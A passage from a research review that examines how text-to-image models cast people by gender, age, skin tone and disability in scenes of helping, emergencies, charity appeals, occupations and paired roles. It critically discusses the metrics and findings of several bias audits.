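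*Disability Representations* (2024) tested four generators with prompts for disabled people. In pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, Midjourney and DALL-E 3, at least 98% of the disabled people shown were in wheelchairs, although most disabled people don't use one. They looked sad in 78% of cases with Midjourney and in none with DALL-E 3, so the sadness depended on the model. The paper also counted anyone who looked 40 or over as "old", which exaggerates the link it found between disability and age.

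*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reviews a separate evaluation in which people with disabilities and health conditions helped write the prompts. They found that the images included tokenistic or inaccurate depictions and showed white people by default.

These results only weakly support the inference that image generators cast disabled people as dependents. The studies counted faces and equipment, but did not record whether someone else was pushing the wheelchair or whether the disabled person was ever the one giving help. A sad face suggests that someone is suffering, and perhaps a victim, but a wheelchair doesn't make anyone dependent, and it lets many users get to work without help.

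Studies of age have the same gap. *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (2024) says that generators either leave older people out or show them as dependent and inactive, but it gives no counts. Derenne, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *DIGITAL AGEISM PERSISTS IN ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE-GENERATED IMAGES*, compared 164 pictures that DALL-E 2 produced at two different times. The full paper, *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (2025), reports that at both times the older adults showed little diversity and mostly neutral or negative emotions. These findings again concern appearance and mood, and DALL-E 2 dates from 2022.

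*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of stories by language models, helps show what researchers would need to look for in pictures. It distinguishes hostile ageism, which treats older people as a burden, from benevolent ageism, which assumes they are incapable and responds with warmth and protection, including help that nobody asked for. In a picture, benevolent ageism would look kind, as when a young woman steadies an old man's elbow on a flat path and both are smiling. Researchers who rated faces for sadness would miss it, but they would detect it by counting who helps whom, provided the audit included scenes where either person could plausibly be the helper.

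The effects of age and place can also compound each other. According to Michigan Public, the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant older Africans on a fashion runway and got people in tattered clothes. The scenes included no helper, and nothing in the request suggested need. Midjourney produced the intended scenes only after Afegbua supplied about 40 reference pictures, including photographs of Afegbua's parents.

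### Charities and stock sites

Generated pictures of aid already circulate widely. In a Guardian investigation, *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, Down (2025) found dozens of them on the stock photo sites Adobe Stock and Freepik. Critics use "poverty porn" for pictures that sensationalise poor people's lives to win pity. One picture on Adobe's site, which cost about £60 to license, was captioned "Caucasian white volunteer provides medical consultation to young black children in African village".

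Such a picture isn't good evidence of a model's bias, because whoever made it may have asked for that scene. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, put the responsibility on the customers who want these images. Web captions seldom identify the helper in a scene, but this picture's caption specifies the race of both parties and who treats whom. Alenichev warned the Guardian that generated images could end up in the training data of later models. Images with captions like this one would train those models on white-saviour casting more explicitly than most real photographs do.

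It is unclear how many charities use generated pictures. Charity Digital gives a figure of 16.4% from a survey by The Saltways, a company that makes films for charities and has a commercial interest in real footage. The survey covered 116 professionals, according to *AI-generated imagery in the charity sector…we need to talk* by Bracegirdle, the company's founder, so the figure probably represents 19 people.

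Some of the largest organisations have used generated images in which the main figure is a victim and nobody is helping. The World Health Organization used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco campaign that included a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve." The Dutch arm of Plan International made a video against child marriage with a generated girl who had a black eye. Amnesty International illustrated police violence in Colombia with a generated protester held by riot police. It withdrew the pictures after a backlash that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes.

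The agencies' best argument for generated pictures is that the people in them aren't real and can't be harmed. Amnesty said it wanted to avoid exposing real protesters, and Plan said it was protecting the privacy and dignity of real girls. The WHO did not want to put real children near tobacco or attach the word "starve" to them. Generating a picture is also cheaper. Alenichev and colleagues note that a photographer can cost thousands of dollars and take days to arrange, while a generated picture takes minutes and needs no consent forms. Cuts to American and British aid have made the savings harder to ignore, particularly for small charities.

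Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, replies that the people and places in question are still on display even when no individual is. This point seems right, though limited. While a real girl can refuse to be photographed, no one can refuse on behalf of everyone the picture will be taken to represent. The privacy argument is much stronger for a survivor of child marriage than for a generic hungry child, whom an agency could leave out, and it gives no reason to make the helper white. Plan has since adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children.

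Real photography can have the same problems. At the 2026 panel, Alenichev pointed out that agencies send photographers written briefs, often in charged language, that work much like prompts. Some large charities now refuse to use AI on ethical grounds, and Alenichev accused them of having "polluted the datasets" that smaller ones depend on. Sadki thinks an organisation with colonial habits will get the same picture from an expensive photographer as from a cheap AI subscription.

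Some projects have avoided these problems by involving the people depicted. Breast Cancer Now, a British charity, worked with women who had incurable cancer to generate scenes from the futures they would have liked to live. Benest, who wants charities to give up generated stock images, considers this a good use. The Bond article proposes a similar approach on a larger scale, in which community groups in poorer countries would produce their own images. It doesn't test whether these images would change what a model draws.

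### How viewers respond

Researchers have tested how people react to generated pictures by comparing them with real ones or by varying the explanation given for using them, but they have not varied who is cast in each role. It is therefore still unknown whether donors respond differently to a white helper and a Black one in otherwise identical generated scenes.

The largest collection of reactions to charity campaigns is in the University of East Anglia's report *Artificial Authenticity* (2026), which covers 171 generated images from 17 organisations and more than 400 public comments. Only 80 comments engaged with the humanitarian issue, while 141 were about ethics and authenticity and 122 criticised the technical quality. This happened even though 85% of the images had a suitable label. But people who comment are not typical viewers, and the published figures include no comparison with comments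 on real photographs, which may also be off topic. The figures don't show what happened to donations.

*Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) gives firmer evidence from an experiment in which 1,171 people responded to either real news photos or generated ones with various disclosures. The generated images lowered trust in the news organisation whatever the disclosure said. Trust fell less when the organisation said it used them to protect victims' privacy than when it said it used them to save money.

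Donors may be more accepting of AI used to save money when the saving goes to the cause. MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding* describes experiments in which gifts fell when a charity revealed that it had used AI, but not when the charity said it did so "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". This is weak evidence, because the source is a summary by a company that sells fundraising software. *Wise Giving Wednesday* reports a donor survey in which 55% said an appeal with generated images would discourage them from giving if no member of staff had checked it for accuracy. The question combines objections to generated images with objections to the lack of checking, so some of those donors might have felt the same about an unchecked appeal with real photographs.

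## Who rescues, who cares and who is in danger

Press photographs of disasters have stock characters too. Ever Josue Figueroa, a journalism scholar, examined 106 front-page images of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. The University of Kansas article *Media coverage of hurricanes reinforces images of people of color as victims* reports that the images tended to present people of colour as displaced victims, women as damsels in distress and white men as saviours. In one, a white man carries a woman of colour through the floodwater while she holds an infant. These are Figueroa's interpretations, and the article gives no percentages for the roles.

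A model that had absorbed this convention would put women and dark-skinned people in danger, with white men coming to their aid. *EmergencyBias*, an audit that Tang and colleagues published in August 2026, can be used to check this because it records both who is in danger and who is nearby. Women and dark-skinned people were uncommon in both groups, and most of the people in danger were men.

### How the audit worked

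Five of the seven models were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-image-preview (Nano Banana 2), ByteDance's Seedream-5, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2-pro. The other two, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, were open models that the team ran itself. The six scenarios were a drowning by a riverside, a fall on a subway platform, a fall on a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a spreading flood.

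Every prompt named a place, described the event, such as someone struggling in the water, and asked for the visible reaction of a "nearby person". The team avoided words like "rescuing", which would have decided the bystander's behaviour in advance. Controlled prompts described the bystander with a term such as "female", "older" or "East Asian", while blank prompts included no such term. The team used the regional terms to get a wider range of skin tones. Each model generated ten images for each of 60 prompts, for a total of 4,200 emergency images. The team also generated 1,050 images of matching scenes in which nothing was wrong.

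Three annotator models, which are vision-language models that label pictures, then voted on the gender, age and skin tone of the person in crisis and the nearest bystander. They also described the bystander's behaviour in five channels:

- posture
- orientation, or which way the bystander faces
- physical intervention
- signals for help, such as a phone call
- reactions that don't help

Figures counted as helping only if they visibly intervened, for example by supporting the person or phoning for assistance. Crouching at the water's edge and looking horrified did not count.

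Tang and colleagues calculated helping rates from these labels, which describe how people looked in the finished pictures, whatever the prompt had requested. A bystander who looked like a woman counted as a woman even if the prompt had asked only for an East Asian person. The controlled prompts ensured that the less common groups appeared in the pictures.

### The three scores

The demographic bias score (DBS) measures how far the groups in a role are from equal shares. For n groups with shares p₁ to pₙ, it is the average distance from 1/n:

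DBS = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − 1/n|

Men made up 85.67% of the people in crisis under blank prompts, so men and women were each 35.67 percentage points from half, which is the score for that role. Men made up 68.96% of the nearest bystanders, for a score of 18.96. The audit averages the two scores to get a gender score of 27.32.

This average measures how uneven representation is within each role, but not which gender is overrepresented, which has to be read from the shares themselves. If the people in crisis had been 85.67% women instead, the gender score would still be 27.32, although the pictures would mostly show women in danger with men nearby.

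The help bias score (HBS) applies the same idea to helping rates. If hᵢ is the share of group i's bystanders who help, then

HBS = (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − 1/n|, where sᵢ = hᵢ / (h₁ + … + hₙ)

Under controlled prompts, women helped in 55.64% of cases and men in 61.50%. These rates add up to 117.14, of which women's rate makes up 47.50% and men's 52.50%. Each share is 2.50 points from 50%, so the score is 2.50.

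The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so the gap of almost 6 points between them produces a score of just 2.50. Rates of 2% and 6% would score 25, although they are only 4 points apart. A high score can therefore mean that one group is hardly ever shown helping, or that neither group is shown helping often.

The last measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), compares the mix of actions in two groups. If Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the proportions of action i in each group, and Mᵢ is their average, then

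JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

Two groups with the same mix of actions score zero. Suppose there were only two actions, reaching out and phoning, and men split 60–40 between them while women split 40–60. With natural logarithms, the divergence would be about 0.020, or 2.0 on the audit's scale, which multiplies it by 100. Both groups could help equally often and still differ on this measure. For three groups, the audit averages the divergence across all pairs.

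### Mostly men in danger

These are the shares for blank prompts, pooled across the seven models.

| Group | Person in crisis | Nearest bystander |
|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 85.67% | 68.96% |
| **Women** | 14.33% | 31.04% |
| **Young** | 35.11% | 37.31% |
| **Middle-aged** | 57.03% | 59.25% |
| **Older** | 7.86% | 3.43% |
| **Light skin** | 27.04% | 43.35% |
| **Medium skin** | 68.16% | 50.32% |
| **Dark skin** | 4.81% | 6.33% |

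If every picture has one rescuer and one person in danger, at least 54 in 100 must show a man rescuing another man. At most 14 in 100 can show a man rescuing a woman, because only 14 in 100 show a woman in danger.

The roles the models give women and men also run against the stereotype of women as victims. The models draw few women, but on the same assumption, 68% of those women are bystanders, who are in a position to help, and 32% are in danger, compared with 55% of the men.

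One possible reason is that the prompts described the person in crisis only as "someone", "a person" or "a pedestrian", and many image models default to men when the gender isn't specified. Real accidents may contribute too. According to WHO's *Injuries and violence*, men account for about three quarters of road traffic deaths, and injuries and violence kill almost twice as many males as females. If men made up about two thirds of the people in crisis, as the second figure suggests, 86% would still be about 20 points too high, compared with 36 points if the split were even. The comparison is loose because the deaths include suicides and homicides, which the audit didn't depict, and because people survive most accidents.

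Emergencies seem to make the casting more uneven. The overall DBS rose from 13.82 in calm scenes to 22.13 in the matching emergencies. The gender score rose most, from 15.48 to 27.32, while age rose from 10.69 to 18.46 and skin tone from 15.29 to 20.61. The bystanders' gender score of 18.96 is not far above the calm score of 15.48, so most of the increase comes from the person in danger.

Older people are the clearest case of a group that is both scarce and cast mainly as victims. They make up under 8% of the people in crisis, but they are even rarer among bystanders, so about 70% of the older people in the pictures are in danger. Still, 8% is low given that two of the six scenarios are falls, which the WHO says are the most common cause of death from injury among older people.

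Only skin tone shows a pattern resembling the Harvey front pages, and the resemblance is faint. People with light skin are 27% of those in danger but 43% of the bystanders. Dark-skinned people are about equally rare in both groups, so the difference comes from people with medium skin (steps 4 to 6 on a ten-step scale), who are a larger share of those in danger. That range doesn't correspond to any one ethnic group. Skin tone may also be harder to judge when someone is half under water or surrounded by smoke.

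### Which bystanders help

The controlled prompts produced enough people in each group to compare how often they helped.

| Group | Helping rate | Help bias score | Action difference (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 55.64% | 2.50 | 5.18 |
| **Men** | 61.50% | | |
| **Young** | 55.64% | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| **Middle-aged** | 61.56% | | |
| **Older** | 64.92% | | |
| **Light skin** | 62.81% | 0.99 | 1.27 |
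| **Medium skin** | 62.30% | | |
| **Dark skin** | 66.85% | | |

Dark-skinned bystanders helped most often, contrary to the white-saviour convention. But they led light-skinned bystanders by only 4 points, and Tang and colleagues give no margin of error. The safer conclusion is that the audit found no sign of the models showing dark-skinned bystanders as passive. The models seldom included dark-skinned bystanders, however, unless a prompt asked for them.

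The same is true of older people, but the paper is inconsistent about them. In its text, middle-aged people are the most likely helpers, while in its table older people have the highest rate. The help score doesn't show which is right, because it would be 1.85 even if the labels on the two rows were swapped. If the table is right, the models readily show older people helping, and the main problem is their absence from pictures for which no age is specified.

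The gender imbalance among rescuers, too, comes mostly from how often men appear in the images. If 69% of the bystanders were men, as with blank prompts, and men and women helped at the rates in the table, men would make up about 71% of the helpers. Only about 2 points of that share would come from men's higher rate of helping. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two kinds of prompt.

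Men and women in the images differ more in how they help than in how often. The largest gender difference was in physical intervention, which means stepping in directly. The helping rate doesn't show this, because at a drowning it counts someone who phones from the bank the same as someone who wades in. Some of the difference may reflect real behaviour. OpenTextBC's *Other determinants of helping*, part of an online textbook, says that men are generally more likely to help when physical strength is needed, but that this doesn't make women less helpful overall. Equal rates of wading in may therefore be the wrong benchmark for a drowning, but strength doesn't justify a gap in who supports a person who has collapsed on a pavement.

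### Differences between the models

The pooled figures conceal large differences between the seven models.

| Model | Gender skew with blank prompts (DBS) | Gender help score (HBS) | Overall help score (HBS) | Overall action difference (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seedream-5** | 20.00 | 22.54 | 11.54 | 4.87 |
| **FLUX.2-pro** | 30.00 | 5.38 | 4.07 | 2.76 |
| **Gemini-3.1** | 9.32 | 3.91 | 6.26 | 4.33 |
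| **GPT-Image-1.5** | 28.33 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 3.62 |
| **Qwen-Image-2** | 28.95 | 7.64 | 6.69 | 2.53 |
| **Qwen-Image-2512** | 44.74 | 5.58 | 4.40 | 3.58 |
| **FLUX.1-dev** | 44.64 | 6.12 | 4.19 | 2.14 |

Seedream-5 and GPT-Image-1.5 show why an audit has to measure who appears separately from the roles they play. Seedream-5 has the second-lowest gender skew in who appears, but by far the highest gender help score. GPT-Image-1.5 has a considerably larger skew in who appears, yet men and women help at almost the same rate in its pictures. Someone who compared the two only by counting men and women would choose Seedream-5, which has the greater gender bias in roles.

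Seedream-5's score of 22.54 means one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the gender that helped less did so in at most 38% of cases. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show which gender helped more. GPT-Image-1.5's score of 1.95 means the higher rate was only about 8% above the lower one.

The missing sign also explains why the models' gender scores average 7.59 when the pooled score is only 2.50. If 70% of men and 50% of women help in one model's pictures, and the rates are reversed in another's, each model scores 8.3. But if their pictures are pooled in equal numbers, both genders help 60% of the time and the score is zero. Some of the seven models therefore probably show women helping more often than men. Chance differences also inflate the scores of individual models, because a deviation in either direction counts as bias.

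Tang and colleagues conclude that behavioural bias is strongest for gender, but their figures support this less firmly than they suggest. They write that gender has the highest average on both behavioural measures, but the average action difference across models is higher for skin tone (4.09) than for gender (3.59). They also say that Gemini-3.1 has the highest overall action difference, although Seedream-5's is higher. Without Seedream-5, the average help score for gender falls from 7.59 to about 5.1, not much above skin tone's 4.3, so the gender gap in helping comes largely from that model. They tested a correction, ActionAlign, but only on FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, neither of which has an especially large gap.

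### Care and everyday work

Most helping happens outside emergencies. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers everyday scenes, using 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender. Of these, 1,405 described activities that American crowd workers had reported doing recently, such as baking or mowing the lawn. The rest named places, objects and occupations.

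The researchers wrote each prompt in five versions, beginning with phrases such as "a person", "someone" or "a colleague". They generated 40 images per version with each of five open models from 2024, two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion. An object detector found the people in each image, and a vision-language model judged each person's gender from a cropped picture, to reduce the influence of backgrounds such as a kitchen or a garage. Filtering reduced 3.2 million images to 2,293,295.

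The share of women varied enormously between groups of similar prompts.

| Type of scene | Images showing women |
|---|---|
| Nursing jobs | 96% |
| Baby care | 88% |
| Care jobs | 86% |
| Volunteering | 82% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Yard work | 16% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |
| Mowing | 3% |
| Construction jobs | 1% |

The images mostly show women in scenes of care and men in scenes of technical or physical work. Housework is divided similarly, with women doing the dishes (66%) and men doing repairs and other outdoor work (95%). The models generally drew more men than women, so the care scenes are exceptions.

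Some of this reflects who does these jobs. Girrbach and colleagues compared the models' images of 365 occupations with American labour statistics and found that the models usually exaggerated the male majority in jobs that men dominate. In jobs done mostly by women, the Flux models exaggerated the female majority more often than they reduced it, while two of the three Stable Diffusion models reduced it more often. The study has no comparable statistics for activities such as volunteering.

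The everyday study can't show who helps whom, because it discarded every image that contained both a man and a woman. It was designed to measure which gender generators show for a prompt, and a mixed image gives no single answer. It is still plausible that generators show women helping in calm settings and men in dangerous ones, as these results and the emergency audit seem to suggest. Nano Banana Pro's pictures of a volunteer in Africa fit this pattern, since most of them show a woman.

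Filtering out pictures that show both women and men could greatly change the measured gender balance of a role. Suppose a model draws 100 pictures of volunteering, each with one helper. Forty show only women, ten show only men, and fifty show a man and a woman together. After the mixed pictures are removed, women appear in 80% of those left. Among all 100 helpers, though, women could make up anywhere from 40%, if the man helps in every mixed picture, to 90%, if the woman always does.

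The filter keeps a picture of two women, but the study doesn't record which of them is helping. The baby care results are closer to evidence about roles, because the filter also keeps pictures where the second person's gender is unclear, as an infant's often is, and the adult is presumably the one giving care. Even for these pictures, the study counted women and men without recording who was giving care.

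### Paramedics, firefighters and social workers

Job titles provide another indirect measure. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models, and every nurse they generated was a woman. The researchers judged gender by eye in 15,000 portraits of five hospital professions. The prompts used the plain word "portrait" or one of four variations, such as "corporate portrait" and "beautiful portrait".

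The models differed widely in how often they depicted paramedics, the profession closest to rescue, as men. Men made up almost 100% of paramedics in HunyuanImage 2.1, 93% in both HiDream-I1-dev and Qwen-Image, 67% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 63% in SDXL, but only 9% in FLUX.1-dev. The share also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 21% to 94% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large across different types of portrait.

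FLUX.1-dev's portraits of people in a job can be a poor guide to who appears in its scenes. Women make up 91% of its paramedic portraits, but its accident scenes show mostly men. Its gender skew of 44.64 in the emergency audit means that, averaged over the two positions, about 95% of the people were of one gender. The pooled shares are so heavily male that this gender must have been men.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 100 images per occupation with each of four Stable Diffusion versions, and 94% to 100% of the firefighters were men. Men make up 92% of firefighters in the American workforce, so the images are far from an equal split but close to the actual share.

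Studies disagree on whether image generators associate social work with women. Women make up 82% of American social workers, but Gupta and Brown found them in only about 20% of SDXL's images and 55% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's. Girrbach and colleagues found women in 90% of images for a group of social jobs, averaged over five models that included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The studies worded their prompts differently and used different software to judge gender, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the images themselves.

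### Who relies on whom

Job portraits and the emergency audit provide little evidence about dependents. Park, Min and colleagues (2026) address them more directly in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*. They used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each describing two people without specifying which of them had some trait or difficulty. One prompt involved a blind person and a female nurse, either of whom could be the one who relies on others. The models drew each situation as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and the researchers recorded whether the casting followed the stereotype, reversed it or remained neutral.

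Across GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, 25.9% of the photos followed the stereotype, about 62% were neutral, and the remaining 12% or so reversed the stereotype. The share that followed it was 9.6 points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that these formats amplify stereotypes, but their table supports a more limited claim because reversals were also more common in comics than in photos. Of the comics, 44% followed the stereotype, 37% reversed it, and only about 18% were neutral.

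Comics therefore forced the models to assign roles, and they did so both with and against the stereotype. About 69% of the photos that assigned the role followed the stereotype, compared with 54% of the comics. A single photo often leaves the roles ambiguous, so an audit limited to photos will miss many castings. This does not show that a longer story makes the model more biased. These figures cover traits such as creativity as well as help and dependence.

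Role labels alone would miss some differences in the stories. When the blind person was the dependent, other people helped with practical everyday tasks. When the nurse was the dependent, the nurse tended to be emotionally vulnerable or rely on a man. Another prompt involved a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help. The truck driver failed out of confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist was too busy.

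## Why a second person in the picture brings stereotypes back

When a prompt mentions a blind person and a nurse, the model has to assign who relies on whom, which it doesn't have to do for a portrait of a nurse alone. Assigning these roles can bring back stereotypes that barely appear in the model's single portraits. One possible reason is contrast, since naming two unequal positions may push a model towards a stereotyped pairing, such as a male boss and a female secretary. Another is role collapse, in which a model draws an action in its usual direction even when the prompt describes the reverse.

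### A CEO beside an assistant

Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested the effect of contrast between two figures with the Paired Stereotype Test. They listed 20 jobs that people associate with men, such as sheriff, physician and CEO, and 20 that people associate with women, such as nurse, secretary and assistant. They then gave DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model from 2023, every pairing of the two lists in both orders, which made 800 prompts such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". For comparison, they also asked for each job alone, three times. Crowd workers judged whether each figure looked masculine or feminine.

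The Stereotype Score counts a person as +1 if their apparent gender fits the stereotype of their job and −1 if it doesn't, then averages over everyone:

Stereotype Score = 100 × (people who fit − people who don't) / all people

A score of 100 means everyone fits the stereotype, 0 means half do, and a negative score means most go against it.

Wan and Chang tested power in organisations in the same way, using prompts that paired a senior position, such as manager, with a junior one, such as assistant, in the same line of work. The stereotype is a man in the senior position and a woman in the junior one. The shares of women in the table are calculated from the scores.

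| | Score alone | Score in pairs | Women alone | Women in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All occupations** | 10.00 | 47.38 | 70% | 49% |
| Male-stereotyped jobs | −30.00 | 49.74 | 65% | 25% |
| Female-stereotyped jobs | 50.00 | 45.00 | 75% | 73% |
| **All positions of power** | 4.62 | 18.98 | 66% | 49% |
| Senior positions | −27.78 | 20.38 | 64% | 40% |
| Junior positions | 37.04 | 17.60 | 69% | 59% |

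DALL-E 3 drew mostly women in single portraits, whatever the job, so its score of 10 there does not mean it drew men and women about equally. The two lists of jobs are equally long, so the overall score equals the gap between their shares of women. When people were drawn alone, women made up 75% of the figures in female-stereotyped jobs and 65% in male-stereotyped jobs, a gap of 10 points. In pairs the gap was about 47 points, almost entirely because women's share of the male-stereotyped jobs fell to 25%.

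Women are 49% of the figures in the pairs and 70% in the portraits, so the pairs have less appearance-level bias and would look better in an audit that only counted people. But jobs divide much more sharply by gender in the pairs than in the portraits.

The shares also suggest how this could happen. In the occupation pairs, the women's shares for the two lists add up to almost 100%, as they would if nearly every picture showed one man and one woman. A model that draws one person at a time can vary gender without linking it to the job, but a model that draws a man and a woman together has to make one of them the CEO. If the pictures did show mixed pairs, DALL-E 3 gave the man the male-stereotyped job about three times in four. The totals would be the same if some pictures showed two men and others two women, so this is only a plausible explanation.

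The 37-point rise is too large to be chance, even with so few portraits. Three rounds of 40 portraits scored 20, −5 and 15, so the baseline could be off by perhaps 18 points either way. The results for individual jobs are much less reliable. All three physicians DALL-E 3 drew alone were women, compared with about 43% in pairs, but three portraits are too few to support a claim about physicians.

More stereotyped pictures can also be more accurate if the standard is the actual workforce. Women were 12.5% of the sheriffs in DALL-E 3's pairs, almost exactly their 12.7% share in the American labour statistics that Wan and Chang used. But the pairs exaggerated the male majority among janitors, where 15% were women, compared with 40% in the workforce.

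Every pair in the test combined a job from the male list with one from the female list, so the results can't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of any second person. Pairing two jobs from the male list, such as a sheriff and a carpenter, would help. If contrast matters, DALL-E 3 should draw some of those sheriffs as women again, because neither job is the obvious one for the woman. If it draws more men whenever a prompt mentions two people, both would usually be men.

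Jobs also differ from moral roles. A physician and a nurse are both helpers, and a manager and an assistant may be neither helping nor harming anyone. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that a helper and a dependent in the same picture would contrast in the same way.

### Pairs in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön still cited the DALL-E 3 result as their main evidence that depicting people in pairs brings out bias (*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*). Tang and colleagues wrote in August that researchers had hardly studied bias in how groups act and which roles they hold. *BiasIG* (2026) does include prompts about 11 kinds of social relation.

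Park and colleagues came closest to a repeat when they gave current models ambiguous prompts about two people. Among the photos that made clear which person had the trait or difficulty, more followed the stereotype than reversed it. But they didn't have the models draw the same people alone, so their results can't show that the second person caused the stereotyping. Across photos, storyboards and comics, Korean prompts led to stereotyped casting 7.2 percentage points more often than English ones.

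In a small follow-up with 24 videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, the nurse was often the dependent one in the nurse scenario, rather than the blind person. So two-person scenes don't always bring back the expected stereotype.

When the prompts named no group, more than half of the emergency pictures that Tang and colleagues audited showed two men. That is harder to reconcile with a strong general tendency to pair a man with a woman. Those prompts mentioned only "a person" and "a nearby person", so the tendency may depend on roles that already have a gender stereotype, such as CEO and secretary.

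Experiments on writing suggest that putting a man and a woman in the same story can widen gender differences without making them traditional. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) had models that handle both text and images write about either one character or a man and a woman together. The models' descriptions of women and men differed more in warmth when the two shared a story. But in the main test, which used 1,440 prompts and six models, women were more often the main character in every model's stories, and they usually had the higher status when the two characters differed in status.

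### Asking for a mouse that chases a cat

Contrast concerns prompts that leave gender open, while role collapse is a failure to follow an explicit prompt. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) named role collapse and built a test, RoleBench, to measure it.

RoleBench covers ten actions: chasing, riding, throwing, holding, following, feeding, pulling, lifting, carrying and kissing. Each has a common direction and its reverse, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat, or a woman feeding a baby and a baby feeding a woman. The pair closest to a rescue is a fireman carrying a scientist and the reverse. Malakouti and Kovashka generated 40 pictures for each direction with each of five models, or 800 pictures per model.

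To score a picture, they used a vision-language model that estimates how well the picture matches a sentence. The directional bias score, β, compares two such estimates:

β = match with the reversed prompt − match with the actual prompt

A positive β means that the picture fits the opposite of the request better than the request itself.

| Model | β, common direction requested | β, reverse requested |
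|---|---|---|
| **SDXL** | −26.3 | 23.1 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3** | −29.3 | 17.2 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5** | −33.6 | 20.9 |
| **AuraFlow 2** | −23.6 | 10.1 |
| **DALL-E 3** | −27.7 | 16.0 |

All five models passed in the common direction and failed in the reverse. A model that ignored the direction altogether would get the same scores for both prompts, and SDXL comes close. When Malakouti and Kovashka asked it for the common direction, its pictures scored 84.0 for that direction and 57.7 for the reverse. When they asked for the reverse, its pictures still scored 79.7 for the common direction and only 56.6 for the reverse, so SDXL seems to have drawn much the same scenes for opposite prompts.

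Part of this pattern could come from the scoring model. If that model is also biased towards cats chasing mice, it will give "a cat chases a mouse" the higher score for almost any picture of the two animals, and β will rise even when the generator got the direction right. Malakouti and Kovashka compared β with human ratings and found a moderate correlation of 0.49. An average score also doesn't show what share of the pictures got the direction wrong.

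Models that fail at "mouse chasing cat" can draw "mouse chasing boy". Both scenes must be rare in the training data, so rarity alone can't explain why only one of them fails. Malakouti and Kovashka point out that pictures of cats chasing mice are much more common than pictures of boys chasing mice. They infer that models draw the common reverse scene instead of the one requested.

The measurements fit this account. DALL-E 3 had a β of −11.8 for prompts like "mouse chasing boy", which keep one half of the unusual scene and replace the other, and it also managed their opposites, with a β of −9.9. It could apparently follow either direction when neither was a cliché, although these prompts included extra detail about where to place the figures.

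But a boy also looks much less like a mouse than a cat does. A model that mixes up two small furry animals might keep a boy and a mouse apart simply because they look different. The replacements in RoleBench usually come from a different category. Malakouti and Kovashka preferred this because a dog, for example, also commonly chases mice. The comparison therefore changes both how common the reverse is and how similar the two figures look.

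### Training on half of the scene at a time

Malakouti and Kovashka's training method, ReBind, tests whether a model can learn the unusual scene from its parts. A language model splits "mouse chasing cat" into scenes that each keep one animal in its role, such as a mouse chasing a boy or a boy chasing a cat. DALL-E 3 draws these scenes, a filter removes pictures that show the wrong direction, and SDXL trains briefly on the rest, which include no pictures of a mouse chasing a cat.

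Afterwards, SDXL's β for the reversed prompts fell from 23.1 to 7.9. Human raters preferred its pictures to the original SDXL's in 69% of comparisons. As a control, Malakouti and Kovashka trained SDXL directly on DALL-E 3's pictures for the common and reversed prompts, and β fell only to 14.7. This control is weak because DALL-E 3 often draws the common scene for both prompts, so its pictures would have reinforced the error.

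The improvement looks less impressive when β is split into its two parts. The match with the common direction fell from 79.7 to 65.8, but the match with the request rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. By this measure, the training mainly taught SDXL to avoid the cliché, and much less to draw the scene the prompt described.

The improvement from training also didn't carry over to scenes of care. In another experiment, Malakouti and Kovashka trained a single model on six of the actions, including chasing and lifting. Its β for reversed scenes of those actions fell from 19.5 to 1.4. For two scenes with actions it hadn't been trained on, a baby feeding a woman and a baby kissing its mother, β fell only from 38.3 to 36.4. These scenes most resemble a helper and a dependent changing places, and they had the strongest bias of any group in that experiment.

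ReBind shows that SDXL can learn more about who chases whom without training on the exact scene. It doesn't show whether crowding out is the cause of the original errors, because training on any clear pictures of chases might help a model get the direction right. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one is trained on far fewer pictures of cats chasing mice. If crowding out is the cause, that copy should be better at drawing mice chasing cats.

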